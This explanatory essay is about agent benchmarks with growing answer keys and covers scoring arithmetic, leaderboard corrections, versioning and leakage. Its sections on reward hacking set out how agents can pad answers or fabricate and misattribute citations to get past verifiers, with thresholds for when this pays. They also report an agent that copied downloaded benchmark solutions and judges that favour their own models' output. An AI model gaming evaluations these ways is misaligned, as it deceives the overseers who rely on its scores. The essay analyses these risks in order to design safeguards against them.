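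But only 42 of the 234 tests execute the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source text for a particular change. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent tied at 38.1% on the 42 tests that execute code, so Claude Code's lead over the other two comes entirely from the tests that inspect text.

A test that inspects source text can reject a reasonable answer. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field with a 200-character limit replaced by a field with no limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it or documenting it. The test looked for the name of the unlimited field type in the source, so Claude Code's comment failed. Zhang, Pan and colleagues defend the result, arguing that only the human's suggestion removes the underlying problem. Still, the test checks for one reviewer's preferred fix, and automating the check doesn't make that preference more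 objective.

c-CRAB also has a fixed key, so extra comments earn nothing. When two annotators examined 92 comments from the four tools, they judged 77 of them (84%) useful. The low pass rates therefore partly reflect the tools' tendency to raise different issues from the human reviewers.

Requiring a test to fail before a repair and pass after it would work well for admitting new bugs to a growing answer key. The failure shows that the reported behaviour occurs, and the later pass links it to the code that changed. An agent that reports an unlisted bug would supply the test and, ideally, a fix. The verifier could then run the test, with and without any fix, instead of judging how convincing the report sounds.

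### Finding bugs without a list

In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) use no list of bugs for one part of their benchmark, called Online Arena. They argue that a program's full set of flaws is unknowable, so recall against any fixed list is biased. Agents get 12 hours with each of 11 widely used programs to write inputs that make the program execute code that earlier inputs hadn't reached. They start from the inputs that an automated testing tool accumulated over 72 hours, so the code that is easy to reach is already covered.

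The main score is based on code coverage, the share of the program that the inputs execute. For each of four measures, such as lines and functions, the score is

$$\frac{\text{final coverage} - \text{starting coverage}}{100 - \text{starting coverage}}$$

with coverage in percent and a minimum of zero. An agent that raises line coverage from 60% to 70% scores 10/40 = 0.25 for lines. The number of lines in a program is known, unlike the number of bugs, so this score has a definite denominator.

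The researchers confirm bugs by hand, then report them separately. Five agent configurations made 18 correct detections. Some detections were of the same bug, so the researchers merged those that matched the same problem report or fix in the original project, leaving 13 different bugs in six programs. Matching by fix is more reliable than comparing descriptions because two agents can describe different symptoms of one fault, though a single fix can occasionally repair two faults.

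At least eight of the 13 bugs were each found by only one configuration, so other agents would probably find more. The best configuration found seven bugs and the worst found none, so the counts are also too small for a firm ranking.

Coverage is an imperfect substitute for finding bugs, because an agent can execute a faulty line without noticing the error. In CPython, the standard version of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest coverage score (0.33) but no confirmed bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview scored 0.22 and had two.

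### What a test leaves open

Someone has to choose a test's expected result. Luo and colleagues give an example from a Python library that converts data into typed objects. Users can register their own conversion rules, and a coding agent had assumed that its new function would respect them. An AI reviewer registered a rule that always returns 999 and ran the new function, which returned 1. The library's existing function returns 999 with this rule, so the expected result didn't depend on the reviewer's opinion and the mismatch is strong evidence of a bug.

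Often there is no such standard. One entry in AACR-Bench is about a function that prints an error and stops quietly when it can't read a settings file. According to the comment, other parts of the program "might expect the operation to succeed". A test can confirm that the function stops quietly, but the developers may have intended that. Another entry is about a possible crash when a certain value is missing. A test could trigger the crash by leaving the value out, but it wouldn't show whether the value is ever missing in real use.

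Many valid review comments have no failing test to support them. Luo and colleagues used a model to identify which review comments in their answer key explained a failure of the task's own tests, and it linked only 51 of 880 to a failure. The other 829 may well describe real problems, but the existing tests neither confirm nor refute them.

Passing every test doesn't make a change acceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as they would for a real merge. They could reject a change because it didn't work, broke other code, or had poor code quality.

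If developers fix a reported problem, that is some evidence that it matters. A second part of Martian's benchmark follows new code changes on GitHub and counts an AI reviewer's comment as correct if the developer then fixed the issue. This method needs no prepared key, but Qodo points out that a developer may ignore a correct comment or accept a convenient suggestion that fixes no defect. The maintainer of a growing key could record both whether a test reproduced the reported behaviour and whether the project's developers agreed that it was a bug, since either can be true without the other.

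## How scores and rankings change when the key grows

When a verifier accepts a new answer, the key grows by one entry for every system, including those that never gave that answer. Each addition therefore raises some scores and lowers others, so rankings can change even though no system has done anything new.

### What one admission does to F1

Suppose a system gives *n* answers to a question, *m* of them are on the key, and the key has *k* entries. Precision is then *m/n*, recall is *m/k*, and F1 simplifies to

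$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+k}$$

An admission adds one to *k* for every system, but it adds one to *m* only for the systems that gave the answer. If a system's F1 was *F* before the admission, it changes by

$$\text{gave the answer: } +\frac{2-F}{n+k+1} \qquad\qquad \text{missed it: } -\frac{F}{n+k+1}$$

Because *F* can't exceed 1, a system's score rises at least as much if it found a newly added answer as it falls if it missed that answer. The drop is proportional to *F*, so if two systems gave equally many answers and both missed the new one, the higher-scoring system's score falls more.

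Adding an answer to the key changes scores most when the lists are short. If two systems each give five answers, the key has five entries, and both systems have an F1 of 0.60, adding one answer to the key raises the score of the system that gave it to 0.73 and lowers the score of the system that missed it to 0.55. With 50 answers from each system and 50 entries on the key, the new scores are 0.61 and 0.59. Most benchmarks also average over many questions, so in a benchmark of 100 questions, one added answer changes the overall score by a hundredth as much as it changes the score on its own question.

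Now suppose a question's key has 20 entries. System A gives 25 answers, of which 15 are on the key, four are correct but missing from it, and six are wrong. System B gives 16 answers, of which 14 are on the key and the other two are not among A's answers. The verifier first adds A's four correct answers to the key and later, by mistake, adds three of A's wrong ones.

| Key | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
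|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 entries | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Four right answers added, 24 entries | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Three wrong answers added too, 27 entries | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

B leads on the original key, but A overtakes it when the third of the four right answers is added to the key. B's recall falls from 0.70 to 0.58 even though its 16 answers are the same as before. It falls only because people now know of more correct answers, so the drop doesn't show that B got worse.

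Admitting the three wrong answers to the key then widens A's lead from 0.08 to almost 0.20. About two fifths of that change comes from a drop in B's score, which B could have avoided only by giving the same wrong answers. A's precision now looks as good as B's, although only 19 of A's 25 answers are right. A system can therefore raise its own score and lower its rivals' by getting doubtful answers admitted.

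When a question requires only one answer, the key has to list the correct answers as alternatives, any of which earns full credit. For example, Rishi Kapoor and Matthew Avery Modine both fit the BrowseComp question, which requires one name. If a maintainer listed both names as required answers, an agent that gave only one would drop from an F1 of 1.00 to 0.67.

### How far corrections have reordered real leaderboards

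Corrections to existing agent benchmarks give some idea of how much rankings change. The largest changes were on BIRD, a benchmark in which systems write database queries to answer plain-language questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) evaluated 16 agents on a set of BIRD questions with the original answers and again with corrected ones. On average, an agent gained credit on 16.4 questions, lost it on 8.0, and moved five places in the ranking. The leader fell to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh.

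Two other corrections changed the rankings much less. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a grading fix to the banking tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the runs that Liu re-graded, no pass became a fail. On the official leaderboard of 17 systems, the fix reversed the order of four of the 136 pairs of systems, though it moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports on repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a computer's command line. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

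The τ²-bench fix only added credit, and most systems on Terminal-Bench gained from the repairs. A growing key scored by F1 probably behaves more like the BIRD correction, because each new answer lowers the scores of systems that missed it. But even a correction that moves every score in the same direction can change the ranking if it moves some scores more than others. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), corrected labels for 30 tasks cut the combined score of four agents from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points, enough to change which agents were in the leading group. Removing a batch of wrongly admitted answers from a key could have a similar effect.

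### What a comparison over time requires

A score on a growing key means little without the key version, which is the dated, frozen copy of the key used to compute the score. In the example, A has an F1 of 0.78 on the 24-entry key, and B has the same F1 on the 20-entry key. A table that mixed the two versions would show a tie, but B leads by 0.11 on the older version and A leads by 0.08 on the newer one.

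Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can also make a correction look like progress. On ELT-Bench, which tests agents on building data pipelines, SWE-Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally solved 46 of 203 items (22.66%). After *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected the benchmark, the same agent solved 66 (32.51%) in a new run with the same setup. A reader who saw only the two scores might well think the agent had improved.

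To score every system on the same version, the maintainer needs each system's complete answers, including those that weren't in the key at the time. Suppose B's developer had kept only the counts, 14 listed answers out of 16. The maintainer has since added four answers to the key, and one or both of B's two unlisted answers might be among them. B's F1 on the new version could then be 0.70, 0.75 or 0.80, so nobody could tell whether B is ahead of A, which has 0.78.

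*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for publishing the records of agent runs, argues more broadly that benchmarks that publish only scores discard what later researchers would need to examine the same runs in a new way. According to Liu, the project audited 50 code repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs.

Stored answers matter most for systems that nobody can run again. Companies withdraw models and update products without renaming them, and an agent that searches the web today sees different pages than it did last year. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) note that saved runs from *DataTrace*, their benchmark in which agents trace database errors to their source, can be re-scored even if a company later changes its model. If a withdrawn system's answers are lost, it can't be re-scored on the new key, and the maintainer should rank it only against other systems scored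 on the same old version.

Re-scoring can also introduce errors. Liu re-graded saved τ²-bench telephone-support runs with the benchmark's official command, which identified one type of run by a particular agent name. Four files had a slightly different agent name, so the command rebuilt their runs without some of the tools they had used. It printed warnings but continued, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

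The stored records may be faulty too. HAL, a public leaderboard at Princeton University, keeps 2,334 records of agents working on an airline benchmark. The grader replays the reference solution to find the correct end state, and the software writes those steps into the same list as the agent's steps. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of the records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record shows the full reference solution. Anyone who re-scored those records would credit the agent with answers from the key.

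As an easy precaution, the maintainer can first score the stored answers on the old version. If the result differs from the published score, the records or the scoring program has a fault, which the maintainer can find before publishing anything new.

Each version also needs a change log, ideally one that lists every new entry with its date, the system that submitted it, the evidence and the reason for the verdict. If someone later discovers the three false admissions in the example, the maintainer can remove them, and the scores return to 0.78 and 0.70. Anyone who quoted A's 0.85 can see which version it came from and why it was too high.

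Liu asks maintainers to publish a table of scores before and after every re-grade and to put a machine-readable list of known errors inside the archives. A notice on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the data.

### The advantages of being tested early or late

If nobody updates old scores, the systems tested first have an advantage. Suppose C and D are equally good. The key has ten entries, and each system gives 14 answers. Eight are in the key and are the same for both systems, four are correct but missing from the key and not found by the other system, and two are wrong. The maintainer tests C first, adds its four new answers to the key, which then has 14 entries, and publishes an F1 of 24/28, or 0.86. A year later the maintainer does the same for D. The key now has 18 entries, so D's F1 is 24/32, or 0.75.

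D looks worse because the key used to measure its recall included C's discoveries as well as its own, while C was scored before D's discoveries were added. Re-scoring C on the 18-entry key also gives 0.75. If the maintainer had matched D's answers against the 14-entry key without reviewing the unlisted ones, pool bias would have lowered D's score to 0.57.

For LiveDRBench's list questions, Java and colleagues reviewed every system's answers before scoring any system. This avoids the order effect only among systems evaluated together.

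It also helps to separate answers that a verifier rejected from answers that nobody has examined. In HAL, the software stored ungraded runs as failures. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only 51% of its runs received a grade, and it appeared to trail a specialised agent by 13 points. When Liu graded the remaining runs, the two agents tied. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs graded next to each score. A benchmark with a growing key could similarly publish the share of each system's unlisted answers that the verifier has examined.

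A system tested later also has advantages, because more of its correct answers are already on the key and fewer need to pass the verifier. An earlier system may have had a correct answer rejected because its evidence was weak. If a later system gets the same answer admitted with a better source, re-scoring gives the earlier system credit too, provided that someone kept its original answers.

### When new answers leak

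The biggest advantage of being tested later may be that the answers are already public. Once a new version of the key is published, a model trained afterwards may have memorised the new entries, and an agent with web access may find the key.

Suppose B's developer trains a successor on data that include the 24-entry key. The successor gives B's 16 answers plus the four that A discovered. Its F1 is 36/44, or 0.82, compared with B's 0.70, but it may be no better than B at finding answers. Leakage also makes false admissions harder to detect, because a later model can repeat a wrong entry that it learned from the key, and a verifier might mistake the repetition for independent support.

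Agents have already found benchmark solutions online. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several runs in which an agent called ForgeCode downloaded a solution and copied it into its own instruction file. The maintainers changed the scores of those runs to zero and began to require the full record of every passing run, so that a model could check it for similar shortcuts.

The Terminal-Bench website marks its data with what Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* calls a canary string, a distinctive piece of text with a request to leave the data out of training. This keeps answers out of training data only if developers look for the string and honor the request.

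The dates in a change log can help detect leakage. A maintainer can compare a system's recall on entries published before its training data ended with its recall on later ones. Higher recall on the older entries suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because earlier systems missed the newer entries, which are probably harder. A fairer test would check whether the gap is smaller for an older system whose training data ended before either group was published.

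### How maintained benchmarks number their versions

Widely used benchmarks have begun to adopt software-style version numbers. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that maintainers should release tasks early, fix them often and carry old results forward where they can. Which part of the version number changes determines what happens to those results. The last column of the table below extends the scheme to a growing answer key.

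| Number that changes | Treatment of old results | Example on Terminal-Bench | Similar change to a growing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Run the agents again | New tasks, instructions or time limits | Rewording a question |
| Second | Grade the stored outputs again | Relaxing a test that was too strict | Admitting or removing an answer |
| Third | Keep the old scores | Updating the documentation | Adding a source for an existing entry |

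Admissions therefore belong in the second row, because the agents' answers don't depend on what was on the key. Not having to rerun the agents saves a lot of money. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) in its leaderboard run, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers would have to pay for similar usage after every change that required a rerun. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has kept each agent's output separate from the tests, so that maintainers can grade old output with a corrected test.

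Terminal-Bench's maintainers had released a new major version, 4.0, by late August 2026. They gave every task the same eight-hour limit, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that the latest models always solved and two whose solutions had become public. Snorkel AI reports that version 4.1, in November, kept the remaining 66 tasks and fixed the tests.

Older leaderboards stay open after new versions appear. Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page was updated on 3 September, after 4.0 had appeared. Keeping the versions separate is essential when the tasks change so much. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder 3.0.

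The maintainers of τ²-bench put results from versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs, with a warning that they aren't comparable. HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* has a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, and a link to a set that leaves them out. In December 2025, HAL's maintainers removed one agent's results because its worked examples included questions from the test, and they recorded the reason in the change log on the *TAU-bench Airline* page. When Liu reported the grading and record-keeping errors, the maintainers confirmed them and added warnings within five weeks. But they did not change the stored scores, and a reader who had copied a score before the warnings appeared would not know that it was wrong.

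Kwok and colleagues propose separating old and new tasks more strictly in DataTrace. A program makes most of the benchmark's tasks by introducing faults into working databases, so it could keep generating new ones. New tasks would make the test harder to memorise, but they would also make scores from different years harder to compare. Kwok and colleagues argue that future releases should keep a frozen core of tasks for ranking, publish each version of the rules for generating and admitting tasks, and report scores on old and new tasks separately. Most of this is still only planned, but they do have a frozen set of 64 tasks, each of which an agent attempts twice.

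DataTrace could also use a growing key for its existing tasks. An agent must name the cause of an error and inspect at least half of the items on one accepted path of evidence, so a different but valid investigation can lose credit. Kwok and colleagues found seven tasks, out of 64, in which an agent that follows a single shortest route could fall below that threshold. They want later versions to accept several paths, and they could then re-score earlier agents from the saved runs.

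Their frozen core also suits a growing key. In the example of A and B, recall on the original 20 entries stays at 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B however much the key grows, so it remains comparable across years. But precision on the original key is unfair to A, because four of its right answers count as errors. Recall on the four additions is 1.00 for A and zero for B, but A supplied all four. A maintainer could track progress over time by recall on the original entries, and rank current systems by F1 on the latest version after re-scoring all of them.

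## How a growing key can reward unverifiable answers

Because a growing key can credit unlisted answers, an agent may raise its score by submitting answers it doubts or has made up. Whether the score rises depends on the agent's current F1 and on how likely the verifier is to accept the extra answer.

### When an extra answer pays

Suppose an agent has given *n* answers, the key has *k* entries and the agent's F1 is *F*. It adds one unlisted answer, which the verifier accepts with probability *p*. If the verifier accepts it, the agent's answers, its matches and the key all grow by one. If the verifier rejects it, only the number of answers grows. The agent's F1 then changes by

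$$\text{accepted: } +\frac{2(1-F)}{n+k+2} \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } -\frac{F}{n+k+1}$$

On average the agent gains if *p* times the first amount exceeds (1 − *p*) times the second. With long lists the two denominators are almost equal and cancel, which leaves 2*p*(1 − *F*) > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

$$p > \frac{F}{2-F}$$

For comparison, on a complete fixed key an extra answer pays if its chance of being listed exceeds *F*/2.

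| Current F1 | Chance needed on a fixed key | Chance needed on a growing key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

An accurate fixed key never contains an invented answer, but a growing key can if the verifier accepts one by mistake. The growing key can therefore be more lenient toward invented answers, even though it looks stricter because each accepted answer also lengthens the key.

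The *p* in this formula is the chance that the verifier accepts the answer, which can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is true. The judges tested by Metales and Grabenheinrich accepted none of the true new facts presented without a source, so *p* was zero for those facts. For an invented answer, *p* equals *f*, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. An agent therefore benefits from inventing answers if its F1 is below 2*f*/(1 + *f*). If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, this threshold is 0.18. At the 20–25% implied for DeepFact-Eval, it is between 0.33 and 0.40.

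Suppose a weak agent gives 20 answers, three of which are on a 40-entry key, for an F1 of 0.10. It then adds 100 made-up answers, and the verifier accepts ten of them. The agent now has 13 matches among 120 answers, and the key has 50 entries, so its F1 rises by half to 0.15 even though it has found nothing new. If the verifier kept accepting one in ten, adding more made-up answers would move the score towards 0.18 but not past it, and an agent that started above 0.18 would lower its score by doing the same.

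Padding is more tempting than the table suggests, for two reasons. Admitting an answer to the key also lowers the scores of rivals that missed it, so a guess needs only an *F*/2 chance of admission to help an agent pull ahead of an equally good rival. Most benchmarks also average F1 over many questions, so the incentive to pad depends on the agent's F1 on each question. Even a strong agent finds nothing on some questions, and a rejected guess there doesn't lower its score.

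### How wrong answers get onto the key

An agent can probably get past a careless verifier most easily by citing a real source that doesn't support its claim. In one *OpenBioRQ* case, an agent reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective and cited an identifier in PubMed, an index of medical papers. The identifier belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Of the 4,863 citations in the paper's audit, only 0.7% led to no paper. Among the rest, a judge model found that 15.9% led to the wrong paper, though a judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%. The vaccine figure was roughly correct, but a verifier that checked only whether the identifier worked would have accepted any other number too.

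Checking that a source is on the right subject is of limited help, because a relevant page may not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the commercial models' links worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. As the number of tool calls rose, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although both models' links kept working and their pages stayed relevant.

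Agents also misdescribe papers they are given. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims agents made that a supplied paper came close to a proposed research question. When the agents checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. This self-check is a useful filter, but 5 of the 14 claims it kept were wrong.

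Inventing a source is riskier for the agent, because a program can often catch it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these probably never existed, although some may be real pages that nobody archived. An agent could make up a Weir Lane Bridge and a county archive page to support it. A verifier that has to open the page would reject the answer, but one that gives the benefit of the doubt when a page won't load, as NewsCatcher did with its rivals' results, might accept it.

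Sources can also copy one another. Suppose a travel site, an estate agent and an online encyclopedia all repeat the local history society's wrong date for Mill Lane Bridge. A verifier that requires two sources would find four, but all four repeat one person's misreading of the council's records. How often this happens is unclear. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, one planted document misled agents nearly as often as three did, so copies may do less to persuade an agent than to satisfy a rule that counts sources.

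Some claims pass verification because they are too vague to be wrong. An agent that has analysed hospital records might report that "length of stay reflects a mix of patient and hospital factors". Its code runs and the correlations exist, but a verifier would find support for the claim in almost any hospital's data. Hedging can have a similar effect. In one part of *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, 58% to 90% of the wrong claims about papers, depending on the system, came with an acknowledgment that the research question was still open. A verifier that approves the cautious statement could also let the overstated claim into the answer key.

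An agent can also raise its score by splitting one finding into several true claims. Suppose two agents each give ten answers, five of which are on a ten-entry key, so both have an F1 of 0.50. Both then discover that a model's accuracy is highest when the relevant passage is at the start or end of its input. The first agent reports this as five claims, about the start, the end, the middle and the differences between them, and the verifier adds all five to the key. The agent's F1 rises to 20/30, or 0.67. The second agent reports the finding as one claim, which matches only one of the five new entries, and its F1 falls to 12/26, or 0.46.

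With a fixed key, this kind of repetition lowers the agent's score. Gupta and colleagues observed that agents on DeepSearchQA often failed to notice when two names referred to the same thing, which lengthened their lists and lowered their precision. With a growing key, the same failure can raise the score if the verifier also misses the duplication.

### Verifiers that share the system's mistakes

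A verifier may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The researchers also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question that the judge itself got wrong.

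Both errors matter for a growing key, because the verifier will accept wrong answers when it makes the same mistake as the agent and reject correct new answers that are too hard for it to recognize. But the judges in this experiment had no evidence to read, so a verifier that opens sources should do better.

Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They convert *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ:

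$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on about 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so the second judge would catch fewer than half of the first one's errors.

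Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with one another, so mixing companies made little difference. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a "decision model" from another vendor.

A related problem is that a judge model may favour its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on a task close to an admission decision. Twelve judge models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a program would pass particular tests, and running the tests showed which verdicts were right. Eight of the judges were significantly more likely to pass failing code if they had written it. Six of those eight wrongly passed their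 own code at 1.2 to 2.2 times the rate for unrelated models' code. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were right.

This bias could arise even if GPT-5 doesn't recognise and prefer its own work. Its code tends to fail where it misunderstood the problem, and a judge with the same misunderstanding won't notice. Either way, when an agent is checked by its own underlying model, its errors enter the growing key more often than its rivals' errors do. On a separate test of instruction-following, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

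Other studies have measured favouritism between related models in judgments of quality that no test can settle. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, held the model being judged constant and changed the judge. Qwen models' answers, for example, won 62.0% support from a Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Preference Leakage* (2025) extends the finding to models trained on the output of a model related to the judge. The bias was 8.9% when the judge and the source model came from the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series in one family.

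Judges don't always favour their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points, but a Qwen judge marked its own down by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference for any of the three models it tested. A maintainer therefore can't rely on a fixed correction and would have to measure favouritism for each pairing of verifier and agent.

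### Do agents already pad and invent?

Gupta and colleagues describe agents on DeepSearchQA that cast "an overly wide net of low-confidence answers" to raise their recall. One of their examples is answering "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup. The share of prompts on which an agent gave every answer in the key plus others outside it ranged from 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 11.7% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. Weak agents have low rates only because they rarely find every correct answer. When agents did find them all, between 10% and 21% of responses also had extras, with no clear difference between strong and weak agents.

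These figures show that agents give surplus answers, but not why. The agents may simply have been wrong, and nobody measured how confident they were. They also gave the surplus answers under a fixed key, where each one lowered the agent's precision. Under a growing key, some of those answers would pass the verifier, so agents would have a stronger incentive to hedge.

The most detailed evidence on invented sources comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* by Naboulsi (2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US case law, academic papers and medicine. A third ask about well-known sources, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third about things that don't exist. The study tested twelve open models, from three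 families at four stages of training each. The stages range from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished assistant. Each model answered every question from memory under four prompts, which produced 43,200 responses.

Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. Requesting at least two citations raised the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in models trained beyond the base stage. Requesting an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. In the three base models, requesting citations reduced fabrication from 9% to under 1%, mostly because the models stopped citing. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, but the rise in the trained models hardly changed. Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase fabrication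 most on questions about obscure real sources, but the results didn't support this.

Detecting fabricated citations was hard. A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases, but it agreed with Naboulsi's hand labels on only 46% of a sample of 50. Adding a model judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%, though 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a checker that called everything real would have scored 88%. At least 21 of the program's 27 disagreements must have been real citations that it failed to confirm. In a later sample, only 12 of the 20 citations the program confirmed were real. All the labels came from one person, and even the combined checker was wrong about roughly a fifth of the citations it called fabricated in that later sample, so the difference between prompts is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

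Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without any information on whether the cited sources existed. It scored the finished model's response higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%. A verifier that counted sources without opening them would also reward fabrication, but the experiment doesn't show that a convincing format would earn a reward.

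Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply have been following an instruction to cite sources that they couldn't look up. Nobody changed the reward during training, so the study can't show that rewards caused the behaviour. It does show that some models can invent supporting evidence when a benchmark requires it.

### Why a false admission does lasting harm

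An agent has to persuade the verifier only once to get a wrong answer onto the key. After that, any agent that repeats the answer gets credit for matching the key, even with no evidence. Suppose the city has ten bridges built before 1900, and the maintainer has mistakenly added Mill Lane Bridge to the key as an eleventh. An agent that checks the engineer's register and names only the ten real ones gets an F1 of 0.95, while one that also names Mill Lane Bridge gets 1.00.

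The error may also be hard to correct. Under a procedure like Audit-then-Score, nobody re-examines an entry until a system's answer differs from it, and systems that have learned from the key are unlikely to give a different answer.

Using the benchmark score as a training reward would strengthen this effect, because training would reinforce whatever the verifier accepts, true or not. A weak model wouldn't need to work out the threshold. Responses padded with plausible inventions would score slightly better on average, so training would make them more common. This prediction follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies trained a model against a growing key. The nearest evidence is an experiment, cited by Naboulsi, in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because their scoring was exploitable. The model's bad behaviour spread far beyond those tasks.

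### True answers that strict checks reject

A stricter verifier would keep out more unverifiable answers, but it would also reject true answers whose evidence it can't reach. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own citations. The tool reduced the share of cited web addresses confirmed as broken to under 1%, but left 10–20% undecided because of paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and similar obstacles. When the researchers opened 600 of the undecided addresses in a real browser, 89% were working pages or pages that existed behind a block. Rejecting every undecided source would therefore have excluded mostly real pages.

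In the same study, between 7% and 17% of the addresses cited for academic and professional questions blocked automated requests, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. An automatic check could therefore accept a blog post and reject the journal article it summarises. Naboulsi's judge had a milder version of this problem. Among 6,852 rechecked citations, its results were inconclusive for 3.6% of the medical ones and 2.1% of the academic ones, and its notes mentioned refused access in about a quarter of the inconclusive medical cases.

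Verifiers should do even worse with evidence that exists only offline or in a rarely used language, although these studies didn't measure this. If the only record of a bridge is a handwritten ledger in the city archive, a verifier that relies on a search engine won't find it.

Agents' citation habits add to the bias. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents prefer to cite more popular sites, and that some of their claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the agent didn't cite. A verifier that opens only the cited pages would reject those claims.

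The padding threshold applies to true answers as well. An agent with an F1 of 0.8 needs a 67% chance of acceptance before an extra answer raises its expected score. If the agent is certain of an answer but the source is behind a paywall, and the verifier accepts such answers half the time, the agent does better on average by leaving the answer out. A strict verifier can therefore discourage the strongest agents from submitting answers that are hard to document. The weakest agents benefit from a lenient verifier because it rewards them for making up answers.

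## Safeguards that keep precision meaningful

So far, a rejected answer has carried no greater penalty than any other error. A maintainer can raise that penalty, make the verifier harder to fool, or publish scores that separate doubtful answers from verified ones. Most of these safeguards also deny credit to some correct answers, and researchers have tried few of them on a growing answer key.

### Penalties for rejected answers

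Suppose each rejected answer counts as *c* errors, so that it adds *c* instead of 1 to the number of answers in the F1 formula. With long lists, an accepted answer still raises F1 by about 2(1 − *F*)/(*n* + *k*), but a rejected one now lowers it by about *cF*/(*n* + *k*). An extra answer then pays on average only if

$$p > \frac{cF}{2(1-F)+cF}$$

where *F* is the agent's current F1 with any earlier penalties included.

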